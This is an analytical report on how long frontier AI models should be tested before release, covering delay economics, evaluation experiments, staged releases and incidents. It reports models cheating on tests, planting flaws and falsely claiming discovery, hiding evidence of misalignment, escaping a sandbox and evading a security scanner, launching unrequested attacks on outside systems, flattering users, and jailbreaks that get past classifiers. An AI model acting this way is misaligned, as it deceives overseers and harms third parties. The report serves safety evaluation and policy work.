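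Deliberate misuse departs furthest from the assumption that requests are drawn at random. An attacker searches for a request that works, then repeats it and perhaps publishes it. A jailbreak that would appear in one random conversation in a billion can be used thousands of times a day within a week of being found. For this threat, the useful measure is how much effort skilled red-teamers need to get past the model's safeguards.

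The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. In the extreme case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, only n × (1 − a) of the n runs are informative. Anthropic found a share of 29% in its main behavioural suite for Mythos Preview. At that rate, the developer would need 4.2 million runs instead of 3 million, which is a tolerable increase, but no number of runs would be enough if the model recognised every test.

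Even the 29% case may be too optimistic. A test that offers a chance to do serious harm is likely to look more artificial than a routine coding task, so the model might recognise the tests that matter most. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but testers who can't rule that out have to make their tests more realistic before running more of them.

### The price of another month

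Since no amount of testing removes all risk, a developer has to decide when to stop. The economic answer is to keep testing as long as the expected loss prevented by another month of it is greater than the value lost by delaying the model's benefits. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this works.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a finished model has a serious flaw, and that releasing it with the flaw would cause a loss worth 1,000 months of the model's benefits. If the flaw exists, testers find it at a rate of 1 per month. This means that the chance of its still being hidden after t months is e⁻ᵗ, which is 37% after one month and 5% after three. Once testers find the flaw, the developer repairs it at no further cost. Each month of waiting costs one month of benefits. The total expected cost, measured in months of benefits, is

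t + 0.02 × 1,000 × e⁻ᵗ = t + 20e⁻ᵗ

After t months of testing, further testing reduces the expected loss at a rate of 20e⁻ᵗ per month, while each month of delay gives up one month of benefits. The two rates are equal when e⁻ᵗ = 1/20, so the best delay is ln 20, or about three months. Waiting that long cuts the total expected loss, including the benefits given up during the delay, from 20 months of benefits to about 4.

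If the loss were worth only 50 months of benefits, the expected loss at the start would be 0.02 × 50, or one month. Testing would then never reduce the expected loss by more than the benefits it delayed, so the best delay would be zero.

In general, let q be the chance of a flaw, L the loss and r the monthly rate of detection. The best delay is

ln(q × L × r) / r

provided that q × L × r is greater than 1, and zero otherwise. Because of the logarithm, raising the stakes has a modest effect. In the example, a loss ten times larger would lengthen the best delay only from 3 months to 5.3.

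The speed of testing matters more, and faster testing can either shorten or lengthen the best delay. If testers found flaws at a rate of 10 a month, the best delay would be about 16 days, because they would soon have learned most of what they could. At 0.1 a month, it would be nearly seven months. At 0.04 a month, it would be zero, because testing would be too slow to justify the wait.

This helps explain how people can support waits as different as 14 days and nine months. If testers find flaws at a rate of one per month, a 14-day wait is best when the loss is worth about 80 months of benefits, and a nine-month wait is best when it is worth about 34,000 years of benefits. But if testers find flaws at a rate of one every nine months, a nine-month wait is best with a loss of about 1,220 months of benefits, not much more than in the original example. Someone can therefore support the longer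 wait without assuming such a large loss if they believe that testing reveals flaws slowly and keeps revealing them.

The best delay also depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. If the developer puts the chance of a flaw at 0.1% instead of 2%, the same formula gives zero. The developer may also count only its own revenue and legal costs, while much of the loss would fall on other people.

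The example optimistically assumes that enough testing time would expose any flaw. If half of the possible flaws can't appear in a test at all, the best delay falls from 3 months to ln 10, or 2.3 months, and an expected loss of 10 months remains no matter how long the developer waits. This remaining loss is a reason to restrict or cancel the release. Cancelling may also be right when a model has a short commercial life. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 after 73 days, and a model used for so short a time could not provide enough benefit to justify waiting three months or taking the risk of an earlier release.

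### Learning by waiting and learning through use

Economists have built fuller models of this decision, and their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. An industry should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back and the damage that would follow. Industries where harm would be small should therefore adopt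 first. Adoption should usually begin slowly and speed up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so rapid improvement makes a disaster more harmful. Rapid improvement also means that more of the benefits come in the distant future, and a short delay has little effect on those. Without government intervention, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Industry-specific taxes could correct this. Where governments can't set them, a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries can still help.

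This supports opening a technology to low-risk uses first, but it gives little support for a short pause before one product's release. People in the model learn only by seeing whether a disaster happens. Suppose they start out believing there is a 10% chance that one is coming, and that it would arrive at a rate of 10% a year. After ten uneventful years, their estimate falls to about 4%, but after 14 uneventful days it is still 9.97%. Waits as short as those in AI policy are therefore useful only if people spend them looking for faults.

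Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about a technology's harms equally fast however widely they use it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes that assumption. If regulators discover harms by watching real use, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner and allows an earlier response. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse it. Economic Policy's summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside the market.

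In the formula above, the harms Gans describes have an r of zero until release, so waiting has a downside but reveals nothing about them. This is plausible for a chatbot's effect on schools, but much less so for a model's ability to help make a pathogen, which testers can study in advance. His argument also holds only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the model, which may take years in the case of education. The same reasoning can support caution about scale, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments that can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them.

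*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), works out when it is worthwhile to try an AI system on a limited group before releasing it to everyone. In its model, the harm to society is proportional to the number of users. The chance of learning something useful is (m/k)ᵅ, where m is the size of the trial, k is the number of users that makes learning certain, and α is a number below 1, so each additional user adds less to that chance. If k is the whole population and α is 0.1, a trial with 1% of the population has a 63% chance of producing useful information and causes 1% of the harm of a full release. If α is 0.5, the chance is only 10%. The case for a small trial therefore depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

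Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, so developers left to themselves test too little. The standard remedy, a tax equal to the harm, fails here because a developer responds to it according to its private beliefs, which the regulator can't see. A tax on harm that has already happened has the same weakness. Legal liability works in much the same way, so it would not fix the problem alone either. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a rule in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a limited trial. After the trial, it either allows wider release or withdraws the system.

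They cite the restricted release of Mythos Preview as an example of a developer choosing such a trial. The trial was imperfect because the partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Their experience is good evidence about cybersecurity use but weaker evidence about what the general public would do with the model. The proposed rule also requires a regulator that can tell a good trial result from a bad one and a system the developer can still withdraw.

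In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a more extreme case, which is when to launch an AI far more capable than people that might kill everyone or might cure ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who would otherwise die of ordinary causes. If a successful launch raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately would lengthen their lives on average unless the risk of annihilation were above 97%. Readers who also count future generations, or who doubt the 1,400 years, can reject his tolerance for risk, but his analysis is still useful for showing how the best delay changes with the assumptions.

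Delays in his model are longest when safety work makes moderately slow progress, for the same reason as in the formula above. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

Bostrom then adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe would pass four such tests in a row 41% of the time, and one with a 10% risk would pass them 66% of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures identify the most dangerous systems. The best plan is to launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones, which does better than any fixed delay provided the people in charge are willing to act on the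 results. A fixed waiting period can still be useful when outsiders do not trust a developer to act on them, because outsiders can check a date more easily than they can check the developer's judgement.

### Why a small release limits some harms but not others

When harm grows with use, a staged release can reduce it substantially. Suppose a flaw appears once in a million runs and the developer needs 14 days to diagnose and fix it after the first failure. At 10 million runs a day, about 140 more failures would happen during those 14 days. If a staged release limited use to 1% of that, there would be one or two.

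A small release leads to fewer failures because fewer occur while the developer is responding to the first one. If the developer could stop the model the instant it first failed, either release would produce one failure, and the small release would take ten days on average to reveal it instead of 2.4 hours. A staged release is most useful when faults are slow to diagnose or repair. It may also let staff watch each user more closely and notice a larger share of the failures.

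None of this works for a single irreversible event, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the developer's control, or a user obtaining workable instructions for a pandemic virus. The damage from such an event doesn't depend on how many other people are using the model. In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of a flaw and a loss worth 1,000 months of benefits, a release to 1% of users has an expected loss of at most 0.2 months if the harm is proportional to use. If any group of users would trigger the whole loss, the expected loss is 20 months, the same as for a full release.

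Suppose instead that the event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each run. Doing fewer runs per day then lowers the chance that it happens on any given day. But a trial needs 3 million clean runs to rule out a risk that high, and if the risk is real, the event has a 95% chance of happening during the trial itself.

A small release can still help if the disaster has milder forms that show up first. A model that will one day copy itself elsewhere may make clumsy attempts beforehand, and staff watching a few users have a better chance of catching them. Without such warnings, the developer has to find the danger in contained tests before anyone uses the model, or rely on separate safeguards that would stop the disaster even if the model tried to cause it.

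## What longer testing finds: experiments on evaluation itself

How long a developer should wait depends partly on how quickly testing finds flaws, and nobody has measured that rate directly for frontier models. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model more compute or more attempts, or test a later checkpoint, and measure how much the result changes.

### A bigger budget for each attempt

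A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens it can use on a task, because tokens cost money. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was making progress.

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from raising these caps on their private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8% of the institute's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so an increase from 25 million tokens to 50 million helped about as much as one from 1 million to 2 million. Older models gained less from extra tokens.

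AISI also measured 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is less reliable because, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

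The horizon changes so much because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested larger inference compute budgets in other fields. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer it submitted was right.

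| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
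| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3, on the benchmark's own scale |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because testers already run them with large budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

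Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score on every benchmark, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Tests with this feedback are fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see at once whether an exploit worked, but less so for laboratory work, where a mistake may take days to show. McFadyen and colleagues also scored each model on its best answer, which overstates its practical value if a real user couldn't tell which answer to trust.

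These larger token budgets add fairly little calendar time, so even an evaluator with only a week of access can set a high cap. In the TerminalBench runs, 3.3 hours of work corresponded to about 7.3 million tokens. At that rate, an attempt with 50 million tokens takes about 23 hours, and one with 100 million takes about 45. Testers can run many attempts at once, so with enough machines they could give a model five attempts at each of AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks in about a day. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt, so this would cost about $3,550.

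Tasks that would take a person a week or more are harder to fit into a testing period. At the same speed, one attempt with a billion tokens would last about 19 days, and extra machines would do little to shorten it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones and found that splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where each step builds on the last.

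### Long tasks and cheating

Long tasks are also scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's software suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Once a model can do most of the shorter ones, its estimated time horizon depends on a handful of results.

This became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

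METR estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

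Another week with the same tasks would have done little to narrow that range. METR needed more long tasks and tasks that were harder to cheat on. Such tasks take time to build, because timing one expert on a 40-hour task takes a working week. AISI has timed experts on only some of its cybersecurity tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. But evaluators can do this work before they get access to the model.

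### When the model or the methods change

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that targets industrial control systems. The later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

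Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If two checkpoints each had a 45% chance of completing an attempt, their totals over ten attempts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier AI can do.

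Tests on an early checkpoint can therefore miss abilities that the released model has. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a possible shortcut, in which developers test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that later training changed little. The forum considers the technique unreliable so far. Developers can instead repeat the most important tests on the final version. At 100 million tokens an attempt, repeating The Last Ones would take about two days, plus time for staff to study the results.

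Even if the model stays the same, people get better at using it. The forum warns that months after release, better prompts or tools can bring out abilities that nobody could reach at launch. It suggests that developers leave a safety margin for this or treat their test results as valid for a limited time. A longer test before release would catch only the improvements that the testers themselves discover.

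### Trials with human users

Trials with human subjects are much slower, because people need time to learn and cells need time to grow. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The only laboratory training they received was in safety.

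Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial had too few successes to distinguish a useless assistant from a fairly useful one. They pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction and a more than twofold increase. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

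The models available to participants changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. The results came out on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The trial is weak evidence about those newer models, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

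A trial like this is therefore poorly suited to being a condition of one model's release. Faster analysis could bring the results forward, but the laboratory work would still take eight weeks, and the models in use could change in that time. The trial is mainly useful for interpreting quicker tests. Leading models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they gave these novices little measurable help, so a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a novice could do the work using the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials periodically and applying the results to representative models.

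### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Rare failures also take a long time to test for, since directly ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes 3 million clean runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller sample.

Their method depends on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. It might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Each request therefore has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if no test has produced one yet. Testers measure this probability, p, for several hundred requests and convert it to a score:

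s = −ln(−ln p)

Let F be the fraction of requests that score above s. Among the riskiest requests, ln F falls roughly in a straight line as s rises:

ln F = as + b

Testers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. To forecast the worst request out of 100,000, they set F to 1/100,000, solve for s, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line then predicts a chance of about 1.7% for the worst request in 100,000. A developer could predict this risk without having observed any harmful answers.

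Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk, the more dangerous kind of error, about a third of the time.

How much time this saves depends on the testers' access. If they can read the probability the model assigns to each word, they can measure the chance of a specific harmful answer in a single pass. Otherwise they have to ask the same question repeatedly. Asking 900 questions 100 times each produces 90,000 answers, as many as asking all 90,000 questions once. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping the less promising questions early.

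The forecasts also assume that future users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who adapt to the model, and they did not forecast beyond about a thousand times the number of requests they had tested.

Automation also helps write tests. In the same experiments, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, far more than a human team could write in a week. The forecasts can then help testers decide how to spend a fixed budget, such as whether to use many attacks written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better one. Using the forecasts, Jones and colleagues picked the more effective option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference. Automated auditors like Anthropic's also save staff time, but very long working sessions remain hard to imitate, so automation mainly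 speeds up tests that software can already run realistically.

### When the model recognises the test

Longer or more automated testing does not prevent evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can increase during training. In one OpenAI training run, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Tests on an early checkpoint could therefore underestimate how often the released model will recognise a test. If a model recognises all the tests of one kind, testers have to design new ones, as Apollo Research found with Opus 4.6.

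METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, and thought this made it more likely that the company would also notice something worse. The reassurance is limited, because monitors detect open misbehaviour more easily than hidden misbehaviour.

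METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It believes traditional pre-release testing of any length cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Hours, days, weeks and months

The table combines published estimates with the token speed from TerminalBench. It assumes that testers have enough machines to run separate attempts at once.

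| Test | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| One automated benchmark | Hours | Time allowed for each task |
| Full comparison with earlier models, mostly automated | Days (Frontier Model Forum) | Computing and checking results |
| Agent tasks with 50–100 million tokens | 1–2 days | Each step depends on the last |
| Search for a specific dangerous ability, with expert review | A few days to two weeks, or longer after a worrying result (Frontier Model Forum) | Expert time and better elicitation |
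| Agent tasks with a billion tokens | About 19 days | Each step depends on the last |
| Laboratory trial with novices | 8 weeks, plus preparation and analysis (Hong and colleagues) | Human learning and biology |
| New tests that the model does not recognise | Unpredictable | Research |

Most of these tests can run in parallel, so the total time is closer to the length of the slowest test than to the sum. A well-prepared developer could finish the tests in the first four rows in about two weeks. Safeguard tests and follow-up on worrying automated results have to come later, and a late change to the model means repeating some tests.

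The forum accepts that some testing can overlap with limited use. If early results suggest minimal risk, a developer might give the model to trusted partners, or limit how many requests each user can make, while testing continues. Before the slower tests finish, it might also install safeguards strong enough for any plausible result. The forum's members are AI companies with a commercial interest in early release, but they make an exception for models with large jumps in ability. For these models, a developer may let only essential staff use the model until it has safeguards and monitoring in place.

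The order of the tests should depend on who could cause the harm. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access, so a trial with novices can continue while a small group of trusted partners uses the model. A model that deceives its testers or acts on its own could cause harm inside the company, so tests for those abilities need to come before internal use.

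## What came to light during limited releases, after release and during testing

OpenAI has long argued that careful release is a form of safety work because some faults appear only when people use a model. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 support this argument. Others show that a model can be dangerous before public release, because it harmed outsiders while its developer was still testing it.

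### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the company's policy of iterative deployment by contrasting two views of progress. In the first, very powerful AI arrives in one sudden jump, and developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI took this view in 2019, when it held back GPT-2. In the second, progress is gradual, and developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI now holds this view, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and adds that a series of small improvements gives society time to adapt.

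OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It concludes that developers should combine pre-release tests with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw the model.

Both versions assume that faults will first appear while they are small enough to survive and correct. OpenAI accepts that this may not always hold, and says the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits. It might then keep the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only its outputs. It does not say how strong the evidence of danger would have to be. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this gap. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate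 danger. The burden of proof matters a great deal when testing is short. If a week of tests finds nothing, a developer will release the model unless it requires proof of safety, in which case it will keep testing.

### METR's objection to a gate at release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that concentrate on tests before public release. METR argues that such tests suit cars and toys because those products mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model in secret, or the model might pursue goals of its own, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training. METR points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens need strong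 security long before they have a product to sell.

METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before wide internal use at the latest. It also wants better security, monitoring of internal use and more disclosure about unreleased models. It still considers release testing probably necessary, but insufficient.

Its view of what can be undone helps in deciding where to put a gate. Closing public access ends misuse by outside customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks from that use. But the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights, even if nobody runs the model.

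METR and OpenAI agree that tests before release are not enough, but they disagree about internal use. OpenAI treats it as a cautious first step, while METR treats it as a risk that needs its own tests beforehand. METR's argument is about when testing should start, and it isn't a reason to think that more days of testing just before release would help.

### Limited releases

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it to selected defenders because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before similar models became widely available. Its initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

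Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs took longer, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic noted that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

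These figures bear on OpenAI's claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt, because the time needed depends on the people doing the adapting, and in this case they were short of staff. By convention, the finder of a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it so that users can install a fix. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, so a flaw reported on the day of the announcement would still have had 27 days left. Fable 5 had extra classifiers meant to keep the full hacking abilities of Mythos from the public. But on May 22, only 18 days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

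Limiting a release to trusted partners also works only if nobody else gets in. On the day Mythos Preview was announced, a small group from a private online forum gained access to it, as Fortune (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. When Bloomberg published its report two weeks later, its source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic could cancel the credentials, but the group had already had time to do harm if it had wanted to.

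Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations on June 2 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A larger group can repair more software, but it also has more contractors and passwords through which access could leak.

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were mostly on what people could do with it, whereas Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview at all. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Two days later, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary subscribers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI kept the full abilities for a small group of testers.

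The AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, but the findings appeared on September 28, 25 days after the rollout began. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute ran the model in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on software that other systems depend on, without being asked to and against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

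We can't tell from the publication date when OpenAI learned of the results, because an evaluator can brief a developer weeks before publishing. But customers didn't have the results when they decided whether to use Astra. Refusing users' requests may not prevent attacks like these, because no user requested them. OpenAI's classifiers might have stopped some of the attacks, but the test couldn't measure that because the classifiers were off.

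### Faults found after public release

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, and it released the update because the other results were good.

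Two days after the release, user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours and could not undo the advice people had already received.

Iterative deployment worked here in that use exposed the fault and the developer corrected it within days, but testers had already given a warning. Running the same automated tests for longer would probably have changed nothing. A test for flattery, or a rule letting testers' doubts delay a release, might have prevented the episode. OpenAI later said it would let such concerns block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

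The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is harder to judge because the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was a serious fault. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the export-control order cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. The Department of Commerce lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days.

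*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said Amazon's method of bypassing the safeguards gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed this, and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but American government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards judged them extraordinarily strong.

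Before the launch, government bodies, private companies and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up, since it did not think any developer could prevent them all. Another month of testing might have uncovered Amazon's method, but others would have remained.

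The two sides had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak has to be before a developer must withdraw a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. Without such a standard, longer testing produces more findings but doesn't settle what to do about them.

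Anthropic said the suspension affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also cut off the trusted partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence, and some American organisations got that model back only on June 26. The new classifier Anthropic added also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Any plan that relies on quick withdrawal as the safeguard for an early release should account for these losses, which grow as more people come to depend on the model.

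### Faults found in internal use

The faults that Mythos Preview's 24-hour review missed were mostly rare. Anthropic later examined the model's internal use with software and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour, such as planting a flaw in test software and then claiming to have discovered it, appeared in fewer than one in 500,000. Even if attempts to get around restrictions had occurred in one in 10,000 responses, testers who examined 1,000 responses at random would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

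The review detected some milder forms of the later problems. The model sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, and it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. The testers judged these findings did not justify stopping internal use. Anthropic later said the 24-hour limit had encouraged the testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. It plans to keep the review but rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot, so that technical problems do not use up the time.

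Internal use led to a few dozen significant incidents, but Anthropic believes that its training changes made the final model much better behaved. In this respect, the overlap between testing and internal use benefited the partners who received the model in April, because Anthropic's staff had already encountered the worst versions. A small pilot with outside partners led to no reports of serious incidents of this kind.

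OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. The company began with limited, monitored internal use and then saw behaviour that its existing tests had not covered. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a technical barrier, but this one kept looking for a way round it.

In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked the model to improve a method for training a small language model and to report the results only on the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions for entrants, which were to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published its work. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security scanner that had blocked it.

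OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post, but other people had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries to the benchmark cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival model that another company was evaluating at the time. The leaked material was a useful training method and the harm was slight, but a leaked password or dangerous biological protocol would have been just as hard to retract.

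OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews a whole working session rather than each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company restored limited access.

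OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. A rating based on the outcome can make a dangerous action look minor, which matters when a developer uses such ratings to decide whether to widen access.

### When tests reach outsiders

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20, 2026. That day, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its agents.

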